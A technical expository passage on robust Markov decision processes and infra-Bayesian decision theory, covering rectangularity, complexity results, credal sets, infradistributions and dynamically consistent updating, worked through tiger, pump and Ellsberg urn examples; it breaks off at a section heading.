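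In a standard robust MDP, nature chooses the transition probabilities once, at the start, whereas a player in a stochastic game chooses anew at every step. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows when this difference matters. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, and the agent returns to the levers after either room. If nature decides at the start which lever is good, the agent can try one at random and then always pull the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy earns 4.29. If nature decides anew at each visit, the agent has nothing to learn and can do no better than choose at random every time, which earns 2.37.

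The gap disappears when the ambiguity set is convex. Nature can then also make each lever good with probability 1/2, and the agent earns only 2.37 even if nature has to fix this choice at the start. Grand-Clément proves that for convex state-rectangular sets, an agent that looks only at the current state does as well against both kinds of nature as one that remembers the whole history. The same holds for state-action rectangular sets, even without convexity. In the tiger example, nature's best choice is 0.2 every year, whether or not it can change its choice from year to year.

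If the set is not rectangular, the gap can be large even when the set is convex. Suppose an agent moves between two places, left and right, starting on the left. It has no decisions to make and earns 1 each period it stays put. The probability that it will be on the left next period is unknown and does not depend on where it is now. With a discount factor of 0.9, nature can't push the total below about 4.99 if it must fix this probability once. If nature can choose a new probability each period, it can send the agent right, then left, then right again, so the agent never earns anything. A rectangular set would let nature do the same with a single choice, because the probability could then be 0 when the agent is on the left and 1 when it is on the right.

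### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that reduces a well-known puzzle to this computation. The states are towns joined by one-way roads, and the agent again has no decisions to make. Nature sets the probability of each road out of each town, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must also sum to one. This condition links the towns, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular.

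The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in its home town, so nature lowers the agent's value by delaying its return. With n towns, the condition keeps the average return time to n steps or fewer. Because of discounting, a variable return time gives the agent a higher value than a constant one with the same average. The lowest value is therefore 1/(1 − γⁿ), and nature reaches it only if the agent comes home after exactly n steps every time. This requires a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether a road network allows such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

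If the set is non-rectangular, the solution of the robust Bellman equation can also differ from the best worst-case value. The equation always has a solution, but that solution treats nature's choices as independent across states, even if they are not. Grand-Clément proves that the solution equals the best worst-case value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is state-rectangular once all averages of its members are added. A designer who wants nature's choices to depend on each other across states and still use the equation therefore has to restrict the problem in some other way, for example by limiting the rewards.

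### Algorithms and complexity in 2026

Rectangular problems are much easier, but their difficulty still depends on the type of rectangularity and the discount factor. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies sets described by linear inequalities, the usual format in practice. Under state-action rectangularity, computing the worst-case value of a given policy takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed.

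It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when the discount factor is part of the input and may be very close to 1. Such an algorithm would also solve parity games, two-player games on graphs that computer scientists use to verify software, in polynomial time. Pérez calls this a long-standing open question.

For state-rectangular sets, Pérez proves only that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time. An optimal policy may involve irrational probabilities such as √3 − 1, so we can't always write it exactly as a list of fractions and check it.

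In practice an approximate solution is enough, and Ho and colleagues found a much faster way to compute one for state-rectangular problems. They consider sets in which nature has a limited budget in each state for moving the transition probabilities away from their estimates, and divides it among the actions. To reduce the state's value to a given level, nature has to bring every action down to that level, since the agent would otherwise choose an action that was still above it. The algorithm computes the smallest move that does this for each action separately, adds up the sizes of these moves, and searches for the lowest level that the budget allows. For several common distance measures, this was several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

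The budget also makes the policy less cautious. Under state-action rectangularity, nature can deviate by the maximum amount for every action at once, but a shared budget limits its total deviation across actions. Ho and colleagues note that this typically improves performance, for example when the designer estimates the uncertainty set from data.

### How rectangularity makes policies too cautious

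Even state rectangularity allows the worst case to happen in every state at once. Suppose a designer has estimated 20 transition probabilities from separate data, and each has a 1 in 40 chance of being at least as bad as the worst end of its interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are that bad is about 1 in 10³², yet the robust policy is optimized for this case. The intervals must be even wider if the designer wants a 95 percent chance that all 20 contain the true values, because each then needs a coverage of about 99.7 percent.

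Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the plausible errors form a ball, the smallest rectangular set around them is a box, and the ball's share of the box shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A disc fills 79 percent of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25 percent of its box. The rest of the box lies towards the corners, where many errors are large at once.

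Volume alone doesn't determine how much a policy loses by guarding against the corners. A case where the agent's loss is the sum of 100 errors gives a rough measure. The worst total is 10 in a ball of radius 1 and 100 in the box around it. The excess caution in this case, measured by the ratio of the worst totals, grows with the square root of the number of errors, much more slowly than the ratio of the volumes.

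An agent that plans with a rectangular set can also miss a chance to hedge, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and makes one decision. In A, its best action earns 1 − p on average, where p is an unknown probability. In B, it can decline a bet and earn nothing, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average. If nature may choose p separately in each state, it sets p to 1 in A and to 0 in B. The agent then declines the bet and has a guaranteed expected reward of 0. But if p is the same in both states, a high p lowers the reward in A and raises the reward from the bet in B. An agent that accepts the bet half the time earns p − 1/2 on average in B, so its overall expected reward is 1/4 for every value of p.

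The hedge works only if the agent sticks to its plan. Once it is in B, accepting the bet half the time has a worst case of −1/2, so an agent that reapplied maximin there would decline the bet.

### Softening the minimum

One response to over-caution is to keep taking the minimum, but over a smaller, non-rectangular set. Kumar and colleagues study balls in which nature has a single error budget for all states and actions, and describe each ball as a union of infinitely many boxes, one for each way of dividing the budget. Under a given policy, the worst-case value equals the value under the estimated probabilities minus a penalty. Nature makes this penalty as large as possible by choosing how to divide the budget and the direction of the error. The known proof of NP-hardness does not carry over to these balls because it relies on sets with many flat faces, which leaves open whether a fast exact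 method exists.

Factor models build every transition distribution from a few shared distributions, so an unknown such as the weather can affect many states together. Grand-Clément shows that these models are tractable if the rewards do not depend on the next state. If the rewards do depend on it, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor.

A percentile criterion instead scores a policy by the highest value it achieves with at least a chosen probability. A robust MDP already gives a similar guarantee. If the ambiguity set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true transition probabilities, then the robust policy has at least a 95 percent chance of achieving its worst-case value or more. The actual chance may be much higher, because the policy can also reach that value under many transition probabilities outside the set. A percentile criterion avoids this excess caution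 by applying the 95 percent requirement directly to the policy's value, but it needs a probability distribution over the possible models.

Bayesian-risk MDPs need such a distribution too. Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, start from a prior over the unknown parameters and update it after every observation. At each step the agent computes the expected cost of an action under every parameter value and applies a risk measure to these costs, such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages over the worst share of the agent's belief. The value function depends on both the state and the belief, but it still satisfies a Bellman equation, and each round of value iteration still shrinks the error by a factor of γ. As data accumulate, the belief concentrates on the true parameters, and the optimal value converges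 to that of the true MDP.

In the tiger example, suppose the group believes that the extinction probability without management never changes, and that it is 0.08 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. Managing costs 4.81 under every criterion.

| Criterion | Cost of never managing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the belief | 4.63 | Do nothing |
| Cost not exceeded with 75 percent probability | 4.19 | Do nothing |
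| Bayesian risk, worst half of the belief | 5.04 | Manage |
| Cost not exceeded with 90 percent probability | 6.43 | Manage |
| Maximin | 6.43 | Manage |

The 75 percent criterion gives no weight to the one-in-five chance of a cost of 6.43, whereas the Bayesian-risk criterion doubles its weight from 0.2 to 0.4. The Bayesian-risk criterion would also become less cautious with experience. If the tigers survived ten years without management, the group's probability for the higher risk would fall from 20 to about 6 percent. A maximin agent's ambiguity set is fixed, so the agent would still plan for an extinction probability of 0.2 in the eleventh year.

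These results depend on the extinction probability never changing. If it is redrawn every year from the same belief, only its mean of 0.104 matters, and doing nothing costs 4.83 on average, slightly more than managing. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for distributionally robust MDPs, in which nature chooses a distribution over transition probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. If the probabilities are redrawn independently at every step and the agent never sees them, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP over their means.

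The convergence result for Bayesian-risk MDPs also requires realizability, meaning that the true parameters belong to the family the prior covers. If connectivity rises and falls with the supply of prey, neither 0.08 nor 0.2 is always the correct extinction probability without management, and the group's growing confidence in one of them is misplaced. The maximin guarantee of 4.81 for managing requires only that the extinction probability under management is 0.06 each year, and the bound of 6.43 for doing nothing holds no matter how the unmanaged probability varies between 0.08 and 0.2.

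## Infra-Bayesian agents and their overlap with robust MDPs

In a robust MDP, the designer supplies one ambiguity set for each state and action. An infra-Bayesian agent considers many such sets, treats each as a hypothesis about the world, and gives it a prior probability.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit of an infinite sequence is zero corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this event probability one. Any weighted average of two such distributions also gives it probability one, so the set is convex. A bet that pays $1 if the next even-numbered bit is zero has a lower expectation of $1, while a bet that pays $1 for correctly guessing the next odd-numbered bit has a lower expectation of $0, whichever value is guessed.

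An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis describes the whole sequence, so two different hypotheses can't both be exactly right. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are credal sets, which can overlap. For example, "every even bit is zero" and "every odd bit equals the one before it" may both be true, and an agent that learns both can exploit both. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call any hypothesis that the world satisfies a "true model" and note that there may be several.

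An agent's hypothesis assigns each action a credal set over possible observations. Nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its pick may depend on the whole history. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, who may react to its earlier actions.

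### The prior and the value of a policy

The agent scores a policy by taking its lower expectation under each hypothesis and averaging the results with the prior:

value of policy π = sum over hypotheses i of w_i × (minimum, over p in C_i(π), of E_p[reward])

Here w_i is the prior probability of hypothesis i, and C_i(π) is the credal set that hypothesis i assigns to policy π. The formula reduces to the ordinary Bayesian one if every credal set contains a single distribution, and to pure maximin if there is only one hypothesis.

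Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about the next bit. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.6, the probability of a one is between 0.3 and 0.45. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.4, it can be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that pays $1 if the bit is one is then worth 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = $0.18, and a bet that pays $1 if it is zero is worth 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0 = $0.33. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent can equally well merge its hypotheses into a single credal set by choosing one distribution from each and averaging them using the prior weights. The merged set gives a one a probability between 0.18 and 0.67, so the lower expectations for the two bets are again $0.18 and $0.33.

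Ellsberg's 1961 weighted average has the same form. An infra-Bayesian agent with one hypothesis for the best estimate and another for the set would give every bet the same score as Ellsberg's rule.

### Why hopeless hypotheses drop out

The prior largely prevents an agent that plans for the worst case from neglecting everything else because a meteor might strike at any moment. This addresses a common objection to worst-case reasoning, that the worst case is always terrible. The table scores three actions for an agent that can pull either of two levers or phone home, with rewards between 0 and 1.

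| Hypothesis | Prior | Left lever | Right lever | Phone home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The levers work normally | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A meteor strikes | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Prior-weighted value | | 0.665 | 0.475 | 0.105 |
| Minimum over both hypotheses | | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The left lever beats the right one by 0.19, and the whole difference comes from the first row. The meteor hypothesis gives both levers the same score, so it can't affect the choice between them. The same would be true if it predicted an excellent outcome whatever the agent did. Phoning home has some value even if the meteor strikes, but this matters little because the prior is small.

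An agent with no prior and a single credal set containing both possibilities would phone home. When a reader raised this case, Appel conceded the point and replied that it matters whether the agent has full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor or assigns it a probability.

A pessimistic hypothesis does influence the agent if the agent's actions affect the outcome under that hypothesis. Another reader imagined a hidden enemy who could do more damage with more energy, and worried that the agent would burn energy to keep it from the enemy. Suppose that burning the energy has value 0.5 whether or not the enemy exists, while acting normally has value 1 without the enemy and 0 with it. The agent then burns the energy if it gives the enemy a probability above one half. An infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore depends on its prior as well as its credal sets.

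### Infradistributions

The simplest infra-Bayesian beliefs are credal sets, which Kosoy calls "crisp". Appel and Kosoy introduced the general form, the infradistribution, because credal sets alone do not let an agent revise its beliefs and still stick to its earlier plans.

An infradistribution is a set of pairs (m, b). The first element, m, is an unnormalized measure. It gives each outcome a weight of zero or more, like a probability distribution, but the weights need not sum to one. The second element, b, is a constant of zero or more. For a payoff f between 0 and 1, the expectation is:

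E(f) = minimum, over all pairs (m, b) in the set, of m(f) + b

where m(f) is the sum of each outcome's weight times its payoff. The set must be closed and convex. It must also satisfy E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, so that a payoff that is certain to be 0 or 1 keeps its value. By convention it includes every pair that could be added without changing any expectation, so that two different sets always disagree about the value of some payoff. The full definition allows some negative weights for this purpose, but the pairs that determine the minimum have none.

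Consider a coin and a set built from two pairs. One gives heads a weight of 1 and has a constant of 0. The other gives tails a weight of 0.5 and has a constant of 0.5. Then:

E(f) = the smaller of f(heads) and 0.5 + 0.5 × f(tails)

An agent with $0.50 may bet any part of it on the coin at even odds. If it bets x on heads, it ends up with 0.5 + x after heads and 0.5 − x after tails. The two terms are then 0.5 + x and 0.75 − 0.5x. Their minimum is highest at x = 1/6, where both equal 2/3, so the agent bets about 17 cents. Kosoy has pointed out that with a credal set and utility linear in money, betting either nothing or everything is always optimal. An infradistribution can therefore express degrees of caution that no credal set can.

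An infradistribution can also give a weaker guarantee for distributions that fit the belief less well, whereas a credal set guarantees nothing if the true distribution lies outside it. In the coin example, an agent with a value of 2/3 gets at least 2/3 if the coin always lands heads. If it always lands tails, the agent gets at least 1/3, because 0.5 + 0.5 × f(tails) must still be at least 2/3.

Brittany Gelb's introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses credal sets until its fifth and last part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which uses a newer version of this idea. There, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's belief is a closed, convex set of measures, each with total weight at most one. If the set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller one. The expected loss is the maximum over the set. The degree to which a distribution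 belongs to the set is the largest factor by which it can be multiplied and remain in the set. Members of a credal set belong to degree 1. In the coin example, "always heads" belongs to degree 1 and "always tails" to degree 0.5. The constant of 0.5 in the second pair equals the weight missing from its measure.

### Beliefs as expectation rules

An equivalent definition starts from the function E, which assigns a number to every payoff. A probability distribution gives a linear E, since the expected value of the average of two payoffs is the average of their expected values. For an infradistribution, E need only be monotone, concave and suitably continuous, and satisfy the conditions on 0 and 1. Monotone means that raising a payoff never lowers its value. Because E is concave, the average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values, so an agent can gain by hedging.

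The two definitions match because a concave function is the minimum of all the affine functions that lie on or above it. Each of these functions has the form m(f) + b, so it corresponds to a pair (m, b). This correspondence is Legendre-Fenchel duality. In the crisp case, the determining pairs all have weights that sum to one and a constant of zero. Doubling a payoff then doubles its value, and adding a fixed amount to the payoff adds that amount to its value.

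DRO contains examples of infradistributions that are not crisp. One is the rule that penalizes KL divergence from the estimate P instead of limiting it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the score is:

E(f) = minimum over Q of E_Q[f] + λ KL(Q‖P)

Each distribution Q is a measure with total weight one, and the penalty on Q is the constant added to it. Researchers who used this penalty were therefore already using beliefs with added constants, but for a different purpose. Infra-Bayesian agents use the constants to track what they would have earned if they had observed something else.

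### Translating between the two theories

The infra-Bayesian literature usually frames sequential problems in terms of losses, and uses the prefix "supra" when the agent evaluates a loss by its highest expectation. A crisp supra-MDP is an MDP with a credal set of next-state distributions for every state and action, so it is a state-action rectangular robust MDP with closed convex sets.

| Robust MDP literature | Infra-Bayesian literature |
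|---|---|
| Nature | Murphy |
| Ambiguity sets for all states and actions | Transition infrakernel |
| Nature's strategy | Copolicy |
| State-action rectangular robust MDP with closed convex sets | Crisp supra-MDP |
| The same problem with independent rounds of one decision | Supra-bandit |

In a supra-MDP, nature may choose a new distribution at every step instead of once at the start, so the model directly includes a world where the tigers' extinction probability varies from year to year. Grand-Clément's result implies that, for state-action rectangular sets, letting nature choose at every step doesn't change the best worst-case value.

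The main results about planning also carry over. With a finite number of steps, backward induction finds an optimal policy. It chooses the action with the smallest loss at the last step, then works backward, choosing at each earlier step the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss from that step on. This is efficient if a computer can quickly find the worst distribution in each set. If the set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, the computer only has to check the corners.

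A discounted, infinite-horizon supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Appel and Kosoy's proof starts from an optimal policy and repeatedly replaces what it does after some point with the plan that is best for the state reached, which never increases the worst-case loss. The argument requires the worst case over a whole history to split into separate worst cases for its parts, and rectangularity ensures this.

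Appel and Kosoy describe robust MDPs as the basis of their approach and treat them as stochastic games against nature. Most work on robust reinforcement learning assumes that each ambiguity set is a ball around an estimate and that the agent trains on the model at the centre of the balls. These assumptions fit a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a slightly different physical environment. Appel and Kosoy drop both because they want to study agents that learn from the world itself, where no accurate simulator may exist. Their sets can have any closed convex shape, and the agent has to learn which sets are correct while nature is already choosing from them.

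### Random actions and hidden states

A supra-MDP can also represent state-rectangular problems, where an agent may gain by randomizing. Infra-Bayesian texts usually make policies deterministic and treat using a random number generator as an action. In Grand-Clément's room with two exits, "try exit A with probability 0.73" becomes a single action whose credal set contains the outcomes for every possible value of p. This requires infinitely many actions, one for each probability, but it also lets the designer model a generator that is biased or whose output the environment can predict.

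Non-rectangular problems need a larger model. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. A crisp supra-POMDP adds credal sets for the transitions and the initial state. It can represent the hypothesis that arises from any set of environments, no matter how nature's choices depend on one another. The construction makes the environment part of the hidden state. Nature chooses the environment from a credal set at the start, and that environment determines the probabilities from then on.

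In Grand-Clément's two-lever example, the agent earned 4.29 when nature had to fix the good lever at the start, but only 2.37 once the set of transition probabilities was convex. In a supra-POMDP, the hidden state records which lever is good, and the credal set contains all distributions over the two possibilities. This set is also convex, but nature can randomize only once, so the good lever stays the same between visits. The agent can therefore still learn which lever is good and earn 4.29.

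This doesn't make the general problem easier to solve. The hidden state may have to contain a complete description of an environment, along with the history so far, and finding the worst case can still be NP-hard.

A prior over several supra-MDPs also leads outside the rectangular case, because the same hypothesis applies at every step. Suppose the tiger group gives a prior weight of w to the hypothesis that unmanaged extinction probabilities range from 0.08 to 0.10, and the remaining weight to the original range of 0.08 to 0.2. The worst-case cost of never managing is 4.74 under the first hypothesis and 6.43 under the second, so the weighted total is 4.74w + 6.43(1 − w). This is below the 4.81 for always managing only if w exceeds about 96 percent. A robust MDP designer would have to choose one of the two ranges.

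The most general version is the fuzzy supra-POMDP, whose transitions use measures that may sum to less than one. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* interprets the missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction. A transition with zero total weight represents something that cannot happen, which robust MDPs have no way to express.

### Merging states

With credal sets, a small model can be true of a world too large to describe in full. Suppose the working pump from the earlier example can be either new or worn. If the owner runs it fast, a new pump breaks overnight with probability 0.05 and becomes worn with probability 0.20, and a worn pump breaks with probability 0.10. Running it slowly changes nothing. The rewards and the discount factor are the same as before.

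An owner who can't tell a new pump from a worn one can merge the two states into one, "working". For each action, the merged state's credal set contains the next-state distributions of the original states, with the next states merged in the same way, and all weighted averages of those distributions. When the pump runs fast, the probability of a breakdown then ranges from 0.05 to 0.10, as in the owner's original problem.

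The true probability of a breakdown lies in this set whatever the pump's condition. The full MDP is therefore one of the strategies open to nature in the small model, so any lower bound on a policy's reward in the small model also holds for the real pump. Nature must be able to choose p anew because the probability of a breakdown rises as the pump wears out.

| Policy, starting with a new pump | Guarantee from the merged model | True value |
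|---|---|---|
| Always run fast | $52.63 | $59.92 |
| Always run slowly | $60 | $60 |
| Run fast while new, slowly once worn | Not available | $64 |

The best policy in the small model is to run slowly, and its guarantee of $60 is correct. An owner who could see the wear would earn $4 more. Merged states must all have the same rewards, as they do here. Otherwise, the model must also allow for the worst reward among them. Merging too many states makes the credal sets so wide that the guarantees become useless.

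Some researchers handle imperfect models with regret bounds that grow with the distance between the model and the world. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model accurate in every state, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A supra-MDP can use narrow sets where the model is reliable and wide ones elsewhere.

Merging also suggests where a prior over credal sets could come from. A reader of Gelb's series asked how anyone could justify probabilities for hypotheses when the truth is too complex to be one of them. Kosoy suggested imagining a prior over exact descriptions of the world that favours simple ones, then replacing each description with a manageable, coarser set that contains it. The agent inherits the prior without computing the exact descriptions. But someone has to find suitable coarse sets, and the merging procedure starts from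 a full MDP that the agent doesn't have. The procedure shows that small true hypotheses exist, but the agent still has to learn which ones they are.

### Is the worst case necessary?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized infra-Bayesianism for the *Alignment Newsletter*, saw nothing in the theory that forced the agent to assume the worst. He thought an agent that assumed the best would give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match. Risk aversion did not seem to him a sufficient reason to assume the worst, because human risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning and none of the results appeared to depend on it.

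Kosoy replied that the reason to use maximin is its guarantee. If the agent can learn its class of hypotheses and the world satisfies one of them, in the long run it obtains at least the expected reward that can be guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning gives no such guarantee. For example, an agent that knows only that every even bit is zero might have to choose between a bet that pays $0.60 if the next even bit is zero and one that pays $1 if the next odd bit is one. A maximin agent takes the first bet and is certain to get $0.60, while a best-case agent takes the second and may win nothing, even though its hypothesis is true.

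Shah accepted this point. It supports maximin only if the designer wants the largest possible guarantee. A designer who cares more about ordinary conditions could reasonably accept a smaller guarantee in return for a better average.

Shah then asked about an agent that suspects the odd bits are slightly more likely to be one than zero. An agent with ordinary risk aversion would make a small bet, but one with full Knightian uncertainty about those bits would not bet on them at all. Appel answered that the agent can hold both hypotheses. Suppose it gives equal weight to "the odd bits are arbitrary" and "each odd bit is one with probability 0.6", and can bet $1 at even odds on each of 1,000 odd bits. Betting every time could lose $1,000 under the first hypothesis and gains $200 on average under the second, for a value of −$400. But the agent can also bet until it is $20 behind and then stop.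 This loses at most $20 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, the agent has only about a 0.03 percent chance of having to stop, so it still gains almost $200 on average. The value of this strategy is about $90, compared with zero for never betting.

Shah also asked whether the facts determine the agent's set or theorists choose a set to fit the behaviour they want. Kosoy answered that a credal set represents a claim about reality, that the true distribution is inside the set, while a more general infradistribution represents a fuzzy claim that distributions can satisfy to different degrees. This answer is clear for the even bits, but less clear when the constants depend on the agent's goals.

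Minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, is one such case. Kosoy notes that it reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the reward function. In the original pump problem, the benchmark for regret is the better of the two fixed policies for the true p. Running slowly has a regret of up to $8.97 and running fast a regret of up to $7.37, so minimax regret picks running fast, while maximin picks running slowly. To make up for a lower benchmark, we can add a constant to the payoffs under each possible p. The constant is $0 for p = 0.05 and $8.97 for p = 0.10. Running slowly then has a worst case of $60 and running fast has one of $61.60, so maximin also picks running fast.

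Kosoy also cites an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express virtually any guarantee a designer might want. The framework is so general that one can predict little about an agent's behavior from "assume the worst" without knowing its hypotheses. Shah's doubt then applies more to the choice of hypotheses than to the minimum.

The practical value of Kosoy's defence depends on how strong the guarantees are. A technical review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, concludes that researchers can currently prove only "pretty weak" general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners, though it considers it plausible that the theory brings the problem closer to a solution.

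## Changing one's mind after evidence

A Bayesian agent revises its single distribution by Bayes' rule whenever it observes something. An agent with a set of distributions could revise each of them in the same way and then apply maximin to the revised set. This is separate updating, which economists also call full Bayesian updating. It can make an agent abandon its own plan after an observation that the plan already allowed for.

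### How an announcement overturns a plan

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins $1 if the bet is right.

Before the draw, the plan to bet on black is the same as Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. The plan to bet on red is the same as "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3, so maximin picks black.

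Now the agent hears "not yellow". If y is the share of yellow balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, the announcement had a probability of 1 − y. Bayes' rule gives:

probability of red = (1/3) / (1 − y)

probability of black = (2/3 − y) / (1 − y)

The probability of red ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, to 1, if it has no black ones. The probability of black ranges from 2/3 down to 0. The lower expectation is now 33 cents for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, so the agent bets on red.

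Dynamic consistency means that an agent still prefers the plan it made in advance after each observation. Separate updating violates this here. Judged from the start, the later switch to red lowers the agent's guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. If the agent foresees the switch, its only remedy is to avoid hearing the announcement, and it would pay up to 33 cents to do so. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) analyses a similar urn and argues for consistency partly because a consistent agent never loses by receiving free information.

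The agent switches because, after the announcement, the worst urn for a bet on black is the one with 60 yellow balls. Separate updating discards the fact that, with that urn, the agent would have won on yellow two times out of three and would have heard the announcement only one time in three.

No rule can avoid such reversals if it uses only the credal set, the observation and the remaining options. If yellow pays nothing, the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3 and the plan to bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent should plan to bet on red. After "not yellow", the agent has the same information and the same two bets as when yellow paid $1, but in that case the best plan was to bet on black. A consistent rule must therefore depend on what yellow would have paid. This conflicts with consequentialism, the principle that payoffs in situations that can no longer occur should not affect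 a choice.

### The infra-Bayesian update

In an infradistribution, the constant paired with each measure can store what the agent would have earned on yellow. Before the draw, every possible y has a pair whose measure gives red a weight of 1/3, black 2/3 − y and yellow y, and whose constant is zero. After "not yellow", the agent does the following:

1. It deletes the weight on yellow and leaves the weights on red and black as they are, without dividing them by 1 − y.
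2. It multiplies the deleted weight by what yellow would have paid, and adds the result to the constant. With a payoff of $1, the constant becomes y.
3. It rescales the whole set so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1.

A bet on black is then worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, whatever y is. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 at worst, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. The third step changes nothing here because the set already meets both conditions.

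Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the first two steps as a general formula. For a pair (m, b), an observed event L and a payoff g outside L, it amounts to:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the sum of m × g outside L)

If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The constant is then the same for every action, so the rescaling removes it and divides the remaining weights by the probability of the observation.

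If yellow pays nothing, the constants stay at zero. Before rescaling, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 2/3 − y, which is zero in the worst case. The agent therefore bets on red, as planned.

A payoff of 50 cents for yellow shows why Appel and Kosoy needed a belief object more general than a credal set. After the update, a bet that pays f(red) or f(black), each between 0 and 1, is worth:

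½ × f(red) + the smaller of f(black) and ½

After one observation, a bet that pays $1 on black is worth 50 cents to the agent, the same as a bet that pays 50 cents on black. With a credal set, doubling a payoff always doubles its value, so no credal set can represent the agent's new belief, even though the agent started with one.

An agent with several hypotheses updates each one and then adjusts their weights. A Bayesian agent multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave the observation. An infra-Bayesian agent multiplies each weight by the amount still at stake, which is the hypothesis's guarantee if everything goes perfectly after the observation minus its guarantee if everything goes as badly as possible.

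Suppose the agent gives equal weight to Ellsberg's urn and to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays $1, the amount at stake after the announcement "not yellow" is $1 for Ellsberg's urn and 67 cents for the known urn, so the weight on Ellsberg's urn rises from 50 to 60 percent. If yellow pays nothing, the stakes are 33 and 67 cents, and the weight falls to 33 percent. The same announcement can therefore raise or lower a hypothesis's weight, depending on a payoff the agent can no longer receive. This means the weights measure how much each hypothesis matters to the remaining decision and are not probabilities in the ordinary sense.

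### Sets for which separate updating works

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted which sets are allowed, and still updated each distribution separately. They required the sets to be rectangular, a condition that robust MDPs also assume because it makes planning tractable. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by taking the probability of an observation from one member, the distribution that follows the observation from another, and the distribution that follows its absence from a third.

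Nature can then choose the worst case in each branch separately, so the agent's prospects in one branch don't affect which action is best in the other. Separate updating agrees with the plan, and the agent needs no constants. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that, for such sets, the most cautious of their consistent rules coincide with separate updating.

Ellsberg's set is not rectangular for the announcement about yellow. If the urn has no yellow balls, the announcement is always "not yellow", and red then has a probability of 1/3. If the urn has no black balls, the announcement is "not yellow" a third of the time, and red is then certain. A rectangular set must also contain the combination in which "not yellow" and red are both certain, which is an urn with 90 red balls, and, at the other extreme, an urn with only 10. The agent therefore has to give up its knowledge that exactly 30 balls are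 red to make its set rectangular.

With the enlarged set, "black or yellow" guarantees nothing and "red or yellow" still guarantees 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so. It is consistent only because it no longer recognizes the plan that guarantees 2/3.

Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will observe. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", Ellsberg's set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and the remaining probability can be split between black and yellow in any way. A designer who uses separate updating therefore has to know the sequence of observations in advance.

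In a robust MDP with rectangular sets, an agent that solves the problem again from its current state arrives at its original plan, so researchers who worked with such models did not need a special update rule. Non-rectangular sets do require one. In Grand-Clément's example, an agent plans to hedge by accepting a bet half the time in state B, but declines the bet if it reapplies maximin there.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal. On reaching B, the agent weights its payoff there by 1/2 and adds a constant of (1 − p)/2 for state A, where it would have earned 1 − p. The bet is worth 2p − 1, so accepting it half the time gives a total of ½ × (p − ½) + ½ × (1 − p) = ¼ for every p. Declining gives (1 − p)/2, which may be zero.

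### Rules that depend on the plan

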